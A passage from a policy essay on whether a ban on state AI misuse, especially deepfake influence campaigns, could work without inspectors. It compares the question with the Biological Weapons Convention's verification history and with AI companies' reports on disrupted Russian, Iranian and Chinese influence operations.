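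The United States objected most to inspections made without suspicion. Mahley told reporters that investigations of particular suspect sites might have some value, though not in the form the draft gave them. An American position of February 1998, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), had likewise opposed routine or random visits but accepted visits to clear up a specific doubt about a declaration.

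### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections can reveal information that is useful in a war. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually both prefer a deal that limits it. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom make one, because a state can prove its good faith by allowing inspections. But inspectors who search a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

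Their model has two states. One may secretly invest in arms, and the other may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own, or war. Under a deal, the second state rewards the first for holding back and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, it has no inspectors and relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Such a deal can work only if

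δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what the cheat can expect to lose. S is the largest reward the other state can offer, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A successful attempt also ends the reward, because in the model a newly armed state reveals its new power to get better terms.

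With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 1, G = 4 and k = 0.1, the deal holds only if the watching state would detect at least 61 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If its spies and satellites cannot detect that many, the first state can open itself to inspectors, which raises τ. But openness also improves the watching state's prospects in a conflict, and beyond some point that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is still safe for the state that opens up. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

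The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and carried out near other secrets. Their starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. UN inspectors needed access to its Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding those programmes. The same office guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the office and to Saddam's palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq was not innocent, as a drug company might be, but its case shows the danger Mahley described, that a state can look guilty because it is protecting something else.

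Other cases turned out better. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them.

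Coe and Vaynman support their theory with a handful of negotiations and what officials thought at the time. This is better evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal than of how often it does. The evidence does not support a blanket rule against bans without inspectors, because such a ban can work if outsiders are likely enough to catch cheating, given how much the cheater stands to gain.

### The same objections applied to AI

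*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares military AI to the problems of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and warns that agreements without credible verification may add little security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on Coe and Vaynman to conclude that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed", but makes an exception for the development of superintelligence, which would be easier to tell apart from civilian work.

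A deepfake campaign is at the opposite end of the scale, with every feature that Coe and Vaynman associate with intrusive inspection. The agency in the invented election case needs no data centre and perhaps only a few people. Mahley's objection that there are too many sites to declare is therefore even stronger for AI than for biology. Pearson and colleagues could answer it by pointing to high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, which are recognisable and fairly rare, but a unit that forges videos looks like any other office.

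States could declare organisations instead of sites. Few government bodies are likely to run covert campaigns abroad, and the list of those commissioning the work would be short even if they hired contractors. But it would include the intelligence services, where the trade-off is most severe. An inspector looking for the order to fake the challenger's confession would have to search operational files, which may also name informants and show whose communications the agency can read. A sensor at the door would not help, since nothing physical distinguishes a forged clip from a training film. Commercial secrets matter less because the agency can buy its tools like anyone else.

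A ban without inspectors exposes nobody's secrets, so the concerns that lead governments to refuse inspectors are not an objection to it. The complaint about random visits does not apply either, because an investigation would begin with a clip that has already appeared. This is close to the suspicion-led investigation that Mahley thought might have some value.

His worry about misleading results does apply here. If nobody traces a fake to the neighbouring government for five years, other states cannot tell whether it has kept its promise or hidden its work well, and they may relax anyway. A wrongly accused government would also struggle to prove its innocence. Suppose that private enthusiasts made the video of the challenger. The neighbour's best evidence would be its intelligence service's files, which it will not open, and a guilty government would also refuse to open its files, so other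 states could not tell the two apart.

Covert campaigns also differ from the weapons in Coe and Vaynman's model in a way that makes a ban harder to sustain. A newly armed state wants its rivals to know, but a state that has swung an election with a forgery would much rather they did not. Success no longer gives the cheat away, so it loses its reward only if somebody catches it, and the condition becomes

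δτS ≥ δλG − k

With the same numbers as before, the watching state now needs to catch 69 per cent of attempts instead of 61, and catching an attempt now includes attributing it. But a state usually gains much less from one campaign than from a nuclear or biological arsenal, which makes cheating easier to deter.

### Whom an unverified ban binds

The critics' most damaging claim is that an unverified ban binds only the governments that would have behaved well without it, while giving cover to those that cheat. The obvious example is the Soviet Union's record under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that American governments make the problem worse because, to protect the diplomatic process, they avoid confronting violators and keep honouring an agreement long after opponents have stopped.

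Even people sympathetic to the 2001 protocol conceded part of this. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, wrote that its provisions would improve compliance "among the willing". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, argued against Bolton that violators would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure. If so, the protocol would not have given them a "safe harbor", since a state that never joins cannot shelter behind its membership. But it would also have worked mainly on states that were not cheating.

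How much this matters depends on what the honest states give up. A country that keeps its word about missiles while its rival builds them may lose a war. A country that gives up deepfakes loses a way of attacking its rival, but it is no more exposed to the rival's deepfakes, because making forgeries does not protect against them. It could still threaten to retaliate, and it could resume quickly if the ban failed, since the tools are on sale. If a rival's forgery decides an election, the loss is real, but the country would have suffered it without a treaty too.

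A more serious objection is that a ban could create false comfort. Ministers might cut the budget for detecting foreign campaigns because a treaty now forbids such campaigns. They do not have to, though, and the objection also applies to the Biological Weapons Convention. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the United States supported the convention despite its limited means of checking compliance. They also noted that Bolton accused several members of cheating but would not say whether the United States would use the convention's consultation procedure, as Cuba had done in 1997 over a complaint against the United States. Anyone who rejects an AI ban for this reason would also need to explain why the 1972 convention is worth keeping.

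### Making a cheater unsure

The protocol's defenders thought the Americans had set the wrong test. The CBW Conventions Bulletin, a quarterly on chemical and biological weapons, argued in its September 2001 editorial, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, that declarations, visits and investigations were meant "to increase uncertainty" in any government wondering whether it could hide a weapons programme. Pearson and colleagues likewise argued that a state doing forbidden work at a declared site could "never be completely certain" that visitors would not notice something odd, or that an inconsistency in its paperwork would not raise questions.

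Mahley had said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield complete information. Pearson and colleagues replied that this is true of inspections under any treaty, and that the fair comparison was with the convention as it stood, which left governments with press reports and intelligence estimates. Coe and Vaynman's result supports them, since a deal needs only enough detection to outweigh the temptation to cheat. The result does not show that the protocol would have provided enough. Mahley's better point was that the visits would not have produced the kind of information that could support a judgment about compliance.

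The defenders' reply is much weaker without visits. The uncertainty they described came from declarations, visits and investigations working together, and the Bulletin asked whether a government that faced none of these would not be "more confident of being able to keep it hidden". Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, had already called on-site investigations an "essential and central" element of a stronger convention. When he and his colleagues rated how well the protocol's measures would deter cheating in 2001, they marked investigations high, random visits good and compulsory declarations only moderate. These ratings are their own judgments, but they come from the protocol's strongest supporters. An AI ban would have no investigators on site and little worth declaring, so its advocates cannot simply reuse the case for the protocol.

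One standard for judging a ban is how unsure it leaves a would-be cheater about being caught, compared with having no ban. For a deepfake campaign, that uncertainty would have to come from sources outside the state that already exist, such as foreign intelligence services, investigators at online platforms, or a defector like Pasechnik. Signing a treaty does not by itself make any of them better at catching a forger, so in Coe and Vaynman's formula, a ban without inspectors leaves τ roughly where it was. It might raise S, the amount a government stands to lose when others catch it, if the signatories agree beforehand on how to judge the evidence and what to do about it. The sceptics are right that a bare promise adds almost nothing to detection, but they have not shown that it adds nothing to the penalty for being caught.

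## The view that a ban is worth having without inspectors

Supporters of bans without inspectors think that a ban raises the penalty for cheats who are caught, and that the promise also changes what governments do even when nobody checks it. Their main evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975 and now has 189 parties.

Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports on the convention's meetings, makes the case cautiously in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He grants that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification, but he gives it a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not become widespread, as many commentators feared they would. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, less flatteringly describes the convention as essentially a "gentleman's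 agreement with diplomatic trappings", which could be accurate even if Guthrie is right, since such agreements sometimes hold.

### What a promise can change

A ban settles in advance what counts as wrong. The United States had an acknowledged biological weapons programme until 1969. Today no government admits to having one. A state that hides its weapons cannot openly train troops to use them, and any scientist it hires may defect, as Pasechnik did.

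A ban also gives accusers a rule to point to. The Geneva Protocol forbade only the use of germ weapons, so without the 1972 convention the Soviet Union could have produced anthrax at Sverdlovsk without breaking any promise. Because of the convention, the ambassadors who protested in Moscow in 1990 could accuse the Soviet government of breaking its word, rather than just object to its policy.

A ban affects which projects get money and which officials get promoted inside governments. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to take any measures necessary to prevent forbidden work at home. Britain passed a law to do this in 1974, and a 1989 American law makes developing a biological agent for use as a weapon a crime that can carry life imprisonment. An officer in either country who proposed a new germ weapon would be asking colleagues to commit a serious crime. The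 treaty also constrains later governments. A later president could have reversed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons by announcing a new policy, but a party that wants to leave the convention must give three months' notice and explain why, which none has ever done.

Little of this works where a government is determined to cheat and its officials cannot object, as in the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek said that he and his colleagues at Biopreparat had believed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, found no sign of a hidden programme, and resigned soon afterwards. An unverified ban makes that excuse easy, because a government can tell its staff that the other side is cheating and they have no way to check.

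Supporters also argue that states can strengthen a ban after adopting it. For its first sixty years, the Geneva Protocol had no procedure for investigating violations, and the UN then created one. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention the use of biological weapons, but in 1996 the parties declared that it covers use. They have also added yearly declarations and a small secretariat, all without amending the treaty.

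It is hard to tell how much of the restraint since 1972 the convention caused. In the 1990s American officials spoke of about a dozen countries that had biological weapons or wanted them. In recent years the State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, and has raised concerns about a few others, including China and Iran. That looks like progress, although counts of suspects are unreliable and the earlier ones included some states on thin evidence. But biological weapons are slow, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so many governments might have left them alone without a treaty.

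Deepfakes have none of these drawbacks. They are cheap, work within hours, and do not make the sender ill. Influence campaigns are also covert already, so a ban would not force governments to start hiding them. A ban would affect budgets and careers most in countries where ministry lawyers can stop an operation. It would still be useful there, because those countries have not ruled out deepfakes either, as the Brookings proposal for an internal American review process shows. For other countries, its value depends largely on whether a treaty without inspectors can still produce accusations that third countries believe. The biological weapons convention has tried several ways of producing them.

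### Yearly declarations

The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). By 15 April each government is supposed to fill in a set of forms about the previous calendar year. They cover:

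- research centres, laboratories and biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- scientific publications
- relevant laws
- any past weapons programme
- vaccine factories

Governments send the forms to the support unit in Geneva, which stores them on an electronic platform.

Participation has grown slowly. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first year above a hundred, and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had submitted theirs for that year, and the support unit expected a new record. Still, about two parties in five do not take part, many of them probably because they lack staff rather than because they are unwilling. The October 2025 draft report of the BWC Working Group, the body now trying to strengthen the convention, recommends training courses and would let struggling governments submit partial forms as a first step. A missing declaration is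 therefore nearly useless as a warning sign, because other states cannot tell whether a government is hiding something or lacks the staff to file.

*BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about the completeness and accuracy of the declarations that do arrive, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of the declarations. According to a United Nations transcript, a support unit official told delegates in August 2025 that the parties last changed the forms in 2011, and that those changes were very minor.

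The declarations have never exposed a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, while Biopreparat was still running. Russia acknowledged a past offensive programme on one of the forms in 1992, but by then Yeltsin had already decided to admit it.

The South African case is a better argument for declarations. The apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, while belonging to the convention. It submitted a declaration in 1993 that American and British officials considered incomplete, and the following year their diplomats pressed for a fuller one. The two governments already had intelligence about the programme, but the declaration gave them an official statement they could challenge.

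### Consultation and complaint

A party that suspects a violation can consult the other parties under Article V of the convention and, if that fails, complain to the Security Council under Article VI. All parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.

In 1997, Cuba became the first country to call a formal meeting of all the parties under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that an American crop-spraying aircraft had released insects over the province of Matanzas in October 1996 and that potato plants there had become infested. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to warn another aircraft of his position. After reading submissions from both sides and from other governments, the officials running the process reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was too technical and too much time had passed.

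Russia called the second meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine, and alleged that the United States had paid for military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded laboratories there, under its programme to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union, but said the work concerned public health. Delegates met in Geneva in late August and early September and heard detailed answers from the United States and Ukraine. A handful of states supported Russia, and many more rejected the allegations. Because the meeting worked by consensus, its report reached no finding.

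In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI. Its evidence included an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, but a patent does not show that anyone built the device. UN officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one. Russia proposed a commission of Council members. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

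While waging a war of aggression, Russia took up months of diplomats' time with a charge it could not support. One can read this as proof that the procedures are useless or, worse, a stage for propaganda. But they also did Russia some harm. Had it made the same claims only on television, no government would have had to respond. By bringing them to Geneva and New York, it invited other governments to judge them, and only China voted with it. The procedures worked much less well for finding out the truth, because nobody went to look and the ten governments that abstained did not have to decide who was right.

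Even if the accusation had been true, the outcome would probably have been much the same, because the United States could have vetoed any investigation. No party has ever brought an Article VI complaint against the Soviet Union or Russia, and Moscow's veto is an obvious reason.

### Investigating alleged use

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons without a vote in the Security Council. The General Assembly set up this power in 1987, after UN teams had examined the use of gas in the war between Iran and Iraq. Any UN member may report an attack. If the Secretary-General decides to act, he picks a team from a list of experts governments nominated in advance, and sends its samples to laboratories from a similar list. The team follows guidelines on how to interview patients, handle samples and record who has held them.

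Nobody has yet used the mechanism for an alleged biological attack. Its best test was an investigation of chemical weapons use in Syria in 2013. The Syrian government itself reported an attack in March, but arguments over where the team could go delayed its arrival until August. Three days after it reached Damascus, rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta and killed hundreds of people. Within days the inspectors collected blood, soil and rocket fragments there, and in September they reported that someone had used the nerve agent sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who. Other governments drew conclusions about who was responsible from the rockets' design and flight paths, and states later gave separate bodies the job of naming those behind chemical attacks.

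The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which investigates alleged biological attacks, is the most convincing substitute for the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, though it is not part of the treaty. Governments agreed on its experts, laboratories and methods before any particular case arose, so an accused state has more trouble dismissing the result as a rival's intelligence claim. Its weak point is access, because a team needs permission from whoever controls the site. It also responds only to alleged attacks, so it would have had no reason to search the Soviet Union for stockpiles.

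### Visits by invitation and national accusations

Some governments have voluntarily let foreign experts look at their laboratories. France proposed a system of peer review in 2011 and tested it in Paris in 2013, when experts from other countries studied how France applied the convention. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed with a joint exercise, and Germany opened a military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts in 2016.

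In 2018 Georgia did the same with a laboratory in Tbilisi that the United States had helped build. Russia had been accusing the two countries of doing weapons work there. The visiting experts found nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, but Russia, which had declined to send anyone, kept making the accusation.

Visits like these can reassure governments that are open to reassurance, and the hosts learn something about their own safety rules. The visits cannot catch a cheating state, which will either invite no one or choose what its guests see. The working group's 2025 draft would encourage more visits but describes voluntary activities as "not a substitute" for verification.

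Without inspectors, detecting violations is left to the intelligence services. The US State Department reports every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments, and since 2021 it has said outright that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. In August 2020 the Commerce Department had already restricted exports to three branches of a Russian military institute, including one in Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), because it linked them to such a programme.

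These assessments are the only substitute that regularly names suspected violators, but they also have the least agreed procedure. The public report states conclusions and gives little of the evidence, so foreign governments must decide how far to trust the United States. They have reason to hesitate. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme with mobile production units, but the invading forces found no such programme. The agencies had relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany who invented the units. Earlier defectors had told the truth about Biopreparat, and outsiders in 2002 had no independent way to tell that this one was lying.

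### The attempt to add verification since 2022

A treaty is unlikely to improve if nobody administers it, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff until 2006. The parties then created the Implementation Support Unit with three posts, since raised to four, while the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention employs several hundred people. The unit organises meetings, collects declarations and encourages more countries to join, but it has no authority to question what a government tells it.

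After the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, the parties avoided negotiating on verification for two decades. In 2021 the United States suggested a working group on further measures, which might include ways to "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported. The review conference of December 2022 created one. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, the final document left out many ambitious proposals that had been in the previous day's draft. The working group still got a broad mandate to meet for fifteen days a year and make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, transparency, and scientific cooperation. As in the 1990s, every decision would need consensus.

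On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This seemed a remarkable change, since the United States had rejected the protocol. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He thought it offered a political opening but no technical solution. AI might scan published research for signs of a covert programme or help poor countries with their forms, but nobody he knew of expected it to fill the gap in the convention on its own. Dual-use evidence remains ambiguous whether human analysts or an AI system reads it.

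Little came of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the convention, describes what happened in Geneva that December. The White House had published no plan. The American delegation submitted no paper to the working group, but held a lunchtime event on 15 December at which Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke alongside officials from three other departments. DiNanno listed ways AI could help the convention, such as improving the declarations, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He came to verification in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" but did not connect verification with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how such a system could be made reliable, the speakers avoided the question.

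The working group had hoped to finish that month but did not. The annual meeting of the parties lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked its agenda, according to The Trench. The group continued into 2026 with three more sessions.

By the August 2026 session, delegates were working on a draft report that marked text agreed in formal meetings in green and text agreed informally in yellow. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow at the close. The figure overstates how close the group was to success, because it counts words and doesn't reflect the difficulty of what remains. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had set aside some of the hardest subjects for later. One was whether the new bodies would have to decide everything by consensus. Another was sanctions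 and trade restrictions, a version of the export control dispute that had divided the protocol talks. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes controls on transfers as deeply contested. Even the agreed text was provisional, since no government is committed to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report.

The verification section was mostly green by then, but it would not itself establish any verification measures. The October 2025 version proposes another working group, open to all parties, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". The group would consider on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would normally report to the review conference after next, which Guthrie expects in 2032.

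Much of the bargaining in August 2026 was over what this future group might discuss. The Dutch diplomat in charge of the subject broke the deadlock by proposing three items modelled on Article I of the convention, covering the prohibited activities, the agents and toxins, and the equipment for delivering them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told the meeting that he had kept the wording general to avoid prescribing too much of the experts' discussion. Delegations still disagreed during the session about whether any resulting measures could be legally binding. The United States was among those raising questions about this, less than a year after its president had offered to lead the enforcement effort.

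Guthrie writes that two delegations, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Under a consensus rule, two objectors are enough to block it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned his colleagues that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether the Geneva Protocol might suit the work better, since it covers use and leaves out the disputes over trade.

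The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for fifty years but noted that it has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on their report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

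Supporters of unverified bans can fairly say that the Biological Weapons Convention was strengthened over time. It gained declarations after fourteen years and a staff after thirty-four. But after fifty-four years it still has no verification, and the current talks can at most produce an agreement to negotiate about it. Anyone who accepts a weak AI ban in the hope of strengthening it later should expect to live with the weak version for a long time.

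### What a ban on AI misuse could copy

Declarations are the easiest part to imitate. A government could state each year which of its agencies run information campaigns abroad, what rules they follow on synthetic media, and whether it has ended any past programme. In a similar way, US federal agencies publish inventories of the AI systems they use. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which would matter most to an AI treaty, do not have to contribute to the public inventories.

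International declarations would probably have the same gap, and a state that ran a forgery unit would leave it out of its declaration. The South African case suggests that a false statement can still be useful. If the neighbouring government in the invented election case had declared that none of its agencies made fakes of foreign politicians, a leaked document or a defector could prove that this specific claim was a lie. An official with doubts would also know that the work contradicted the government's declaration.

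A consultation procedure would be simple to set up, and parts of one already exist, such as the American-Chinese incident channel and the directory of contacts for cyber incidents that UN members have kept since 2024. It would have to work faster than the biological convention's procedure, under which Russia asked for its meeting in June 2022 and delegates were still talking in September. With four days left before an election, the target government needs to reach somebody with authority within hours and to know what it may ask. Even a quick denial has some value, because it puts the accused government's answer on record before the evidence comes out.

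The Secretary-General's mechanism looks like the most promising one to copy. A version for deepfakes would face fewer obstacles than the original, because the accused state cannot keep investigators away from a deepfake that is already abroad. States could agree beforehand on a list of laboratories and on rules for preserving files and recording where each copy came from. A finding by three laboratories in uninvolved countries that the port video is fake would carry more weight abroad than the same finding by the target's own security service. As in Syria, the finding would show that someone had used a forbidden weapon, but not who.

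The rules would have to settle who may ask for an investigation. Under the UN arrangement, only a government can. In the invented case, the fake harms the leading challenger, so the government in office might benefit and prefer not to ask. A treaty could let another member state ask, as the UN arrangement does, or the country's own election authority. Governments would be wary of the second option because it would let a domestic body bring in foreign investigators against their wishes.

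Peer review would only partly work for a ban on state misuse of AI. Foreign experts could examine a country's laws and its procedure for approving operations, much as visitors to Paris studied how France applied the biological convention. But they would not get the reassurance that a laboratory tour can sometimes give, since no intelligence service would let them into its offices.

National assessments do not need a treaty, and several governments already publish accusations about foreign influence campaigns. A ban would let them say which commitment the accused state had broken, and a support unit of even four people could keep the list of laboratories up to date and circulate the evidence. None of these arrangements requires entry to a state's agencies, so governments could write them into the first version of the treaty instead of relying on a consensus decades later.

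## The view that watching effects and tools can replace inspection

A government can hide germ weapons in a laboratory, but a deepfake campaign works only if it reaches the people it is meant to deceive. The violation therefore happens in public, usually in the target's own country, and the state can hide only its involvement. On this view, outsiders can verify a ban by watching for the effects of campaigns and monitoring the tools they use, without entering the state's agencies.

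If this view is right, a ban without inspectors becomes easier to sustain. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state had to catch 69 per cent of covert campaigns, that is, notice them and trace them to their authors. If people notice 95 per cent of campaigns, the state has to trace about 73 per cent of those.

A Russian operation in Bolivia went much as the argument predicts. During anti-government protests in May 2026, an audio clip spread in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The fake was therefore exposed within weeks at most, but the Russian connection emerged only on 8 October, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published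 a report on the operation. Nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

### Fakes that few people see

The argument weakens as the audience shrinks. Suppose each person who receives a fake has a one in a thousand chance of passing it to a journalist or official who checks it. The chance that somebody reports the fake is about 95 per cent if an agency sends it to 3,000 voters, but only about 10 per cent if it sends it to 100. Encrypted messaging apps make detection harder because the company that runs the app cannot read the messages, so only the recipients can report a fake.

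One reply is that a campaign nobody notices does little harm. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI does not solve the main problem of influence operations, which is getting content in front of people credibly. OpenAI grades campaigns from 1 to 6 by impact, and Johnson writes that few score above 2. This reply is mostly right for attempts to sway a whole electorate, although a few thousand voters can decide a close race.

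This approach fails when a fake targets one powerful person. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller pressed for his opinions on firing missiles into Russia. In 2025 the US State Department warned that somebody had used an AI-generated voice to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to officials, including three foreign ministers. These attempts became public because people grew suspicious and reported them. An official who is fooled has nothing to report, so nobody can say how many attempts succeed.

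The Russian operators in Latin America also sometimes worked on a small scale. They claimed to have used a fake email address in the name of a regional education directorate, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Fact-checkers may never see emails sent from such an address.

A treaty could deal with this by covering only fakes that a state spreads to the public and leaving private ones to each country's counter-intelligence service. This would exclude some of the most dangerous uses, but governments could expect to notice most violations of the narrower ban.

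### What AI companies see

An AI company can read what its customers type and see when and from where they log in. OpenAI used these records to describe two campaigns in its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

OpenAI called the Russian campaign "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research platform named the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited real staff in the region who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation, and some of it interfered in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Besides the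 water company clip, they spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

But the operators used ChatGPT more to write reports to an unknown superior than to make fakes, and OpenAI learned more from the reports than it could have from the fakes. The operators discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire at the center, so OpenAI concluded that they controlled it and were not merely watching it or working for it. An inspector would have asked for documents much like these, and OpenAI got them without anyone entering a building in Russia. The reports need careful reading because people tend to exaggerate their success to their boss. OpenAI rated the campaign 5 out of 6, the highest score it has given, and cited fact-checks and official denials as outside evidence.

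The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and used these identities to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the invented names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Their social media comments attracted little attention. A ban on deepfakes alone would not have covered this campaign, because the articles contained arguments and the deception was about who wrote them. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier.

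Operators have revealed their own activities before through documents they asked ChatGPT to write or edit. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation whose members had ChatGPT write a performance review explaining how they had built and run the campaign. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT polish work reports that showed how they tried to avoid detection.

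These records do not yet show a responsible agency in the October cases. OpenAI concluded from the Russian operators' language and use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, that they were probably in Russia. The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to the influence business of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more than about any other Russian organisation. That is a lead, but it does not establish that the Russian government ordered anything. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity resembled the work of a firm for hire.

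### What AI companies cannot see

A company sees only its own part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently to paste into other companies' models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but evidence of who made the videos would have had to come from another company.

If a state runs the model itself, no company sees how the state uses it. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then has no account to ban and no log to search. The user can also often remove any provenance mark, which is a signed record or hidden watermark that shows what made a file. An intelligence agency that takes secrecy seriously would run models this way.

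It is a little surprising that so many operators do not run their own models. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed Chinese-linked operations that used ChatGPT to make comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fox 5 New York's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* quotes a description of their choice of American AI over Chinese models as "ironic". The most likely explanation is convenience, which also leads office workers to use ChatGPT when their employers forbid it. But published reports can only include operators whom a company caught, so they are weak evidence of how many agencies already run their own models. Each new report also gives the remaining operators another reason to switch.

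Social media platforms can see a campaign once it has left the agency's computers, whichever model made it. They know when each account was created, which accounts share a device or network address, and which ones post the same material at the same time. In the Chinese case of 2025, the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the performance review, so the two kinds of evidence supported each other. Investigators can use such patterns in several ways to trace a campaign, but an agency can also imitate another group's patterns.

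Company evidence is also a weak basis for a treaty because OpenAI chooses what to look for and what to publish, and outsiders cannot check its logs. The Russian or Chinese government will say that an American company investigates only America's rivals. That is not always fair, since in 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts and linked it to people associated with the US military. But a treaty could not rely on a company's willingness to embarrass its own government. It would have to oblige states to make their companies preserve the records of banned accounts and let agreed investigators read them, and privacy law would make that difficult.

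### Monitoring chips and data centres

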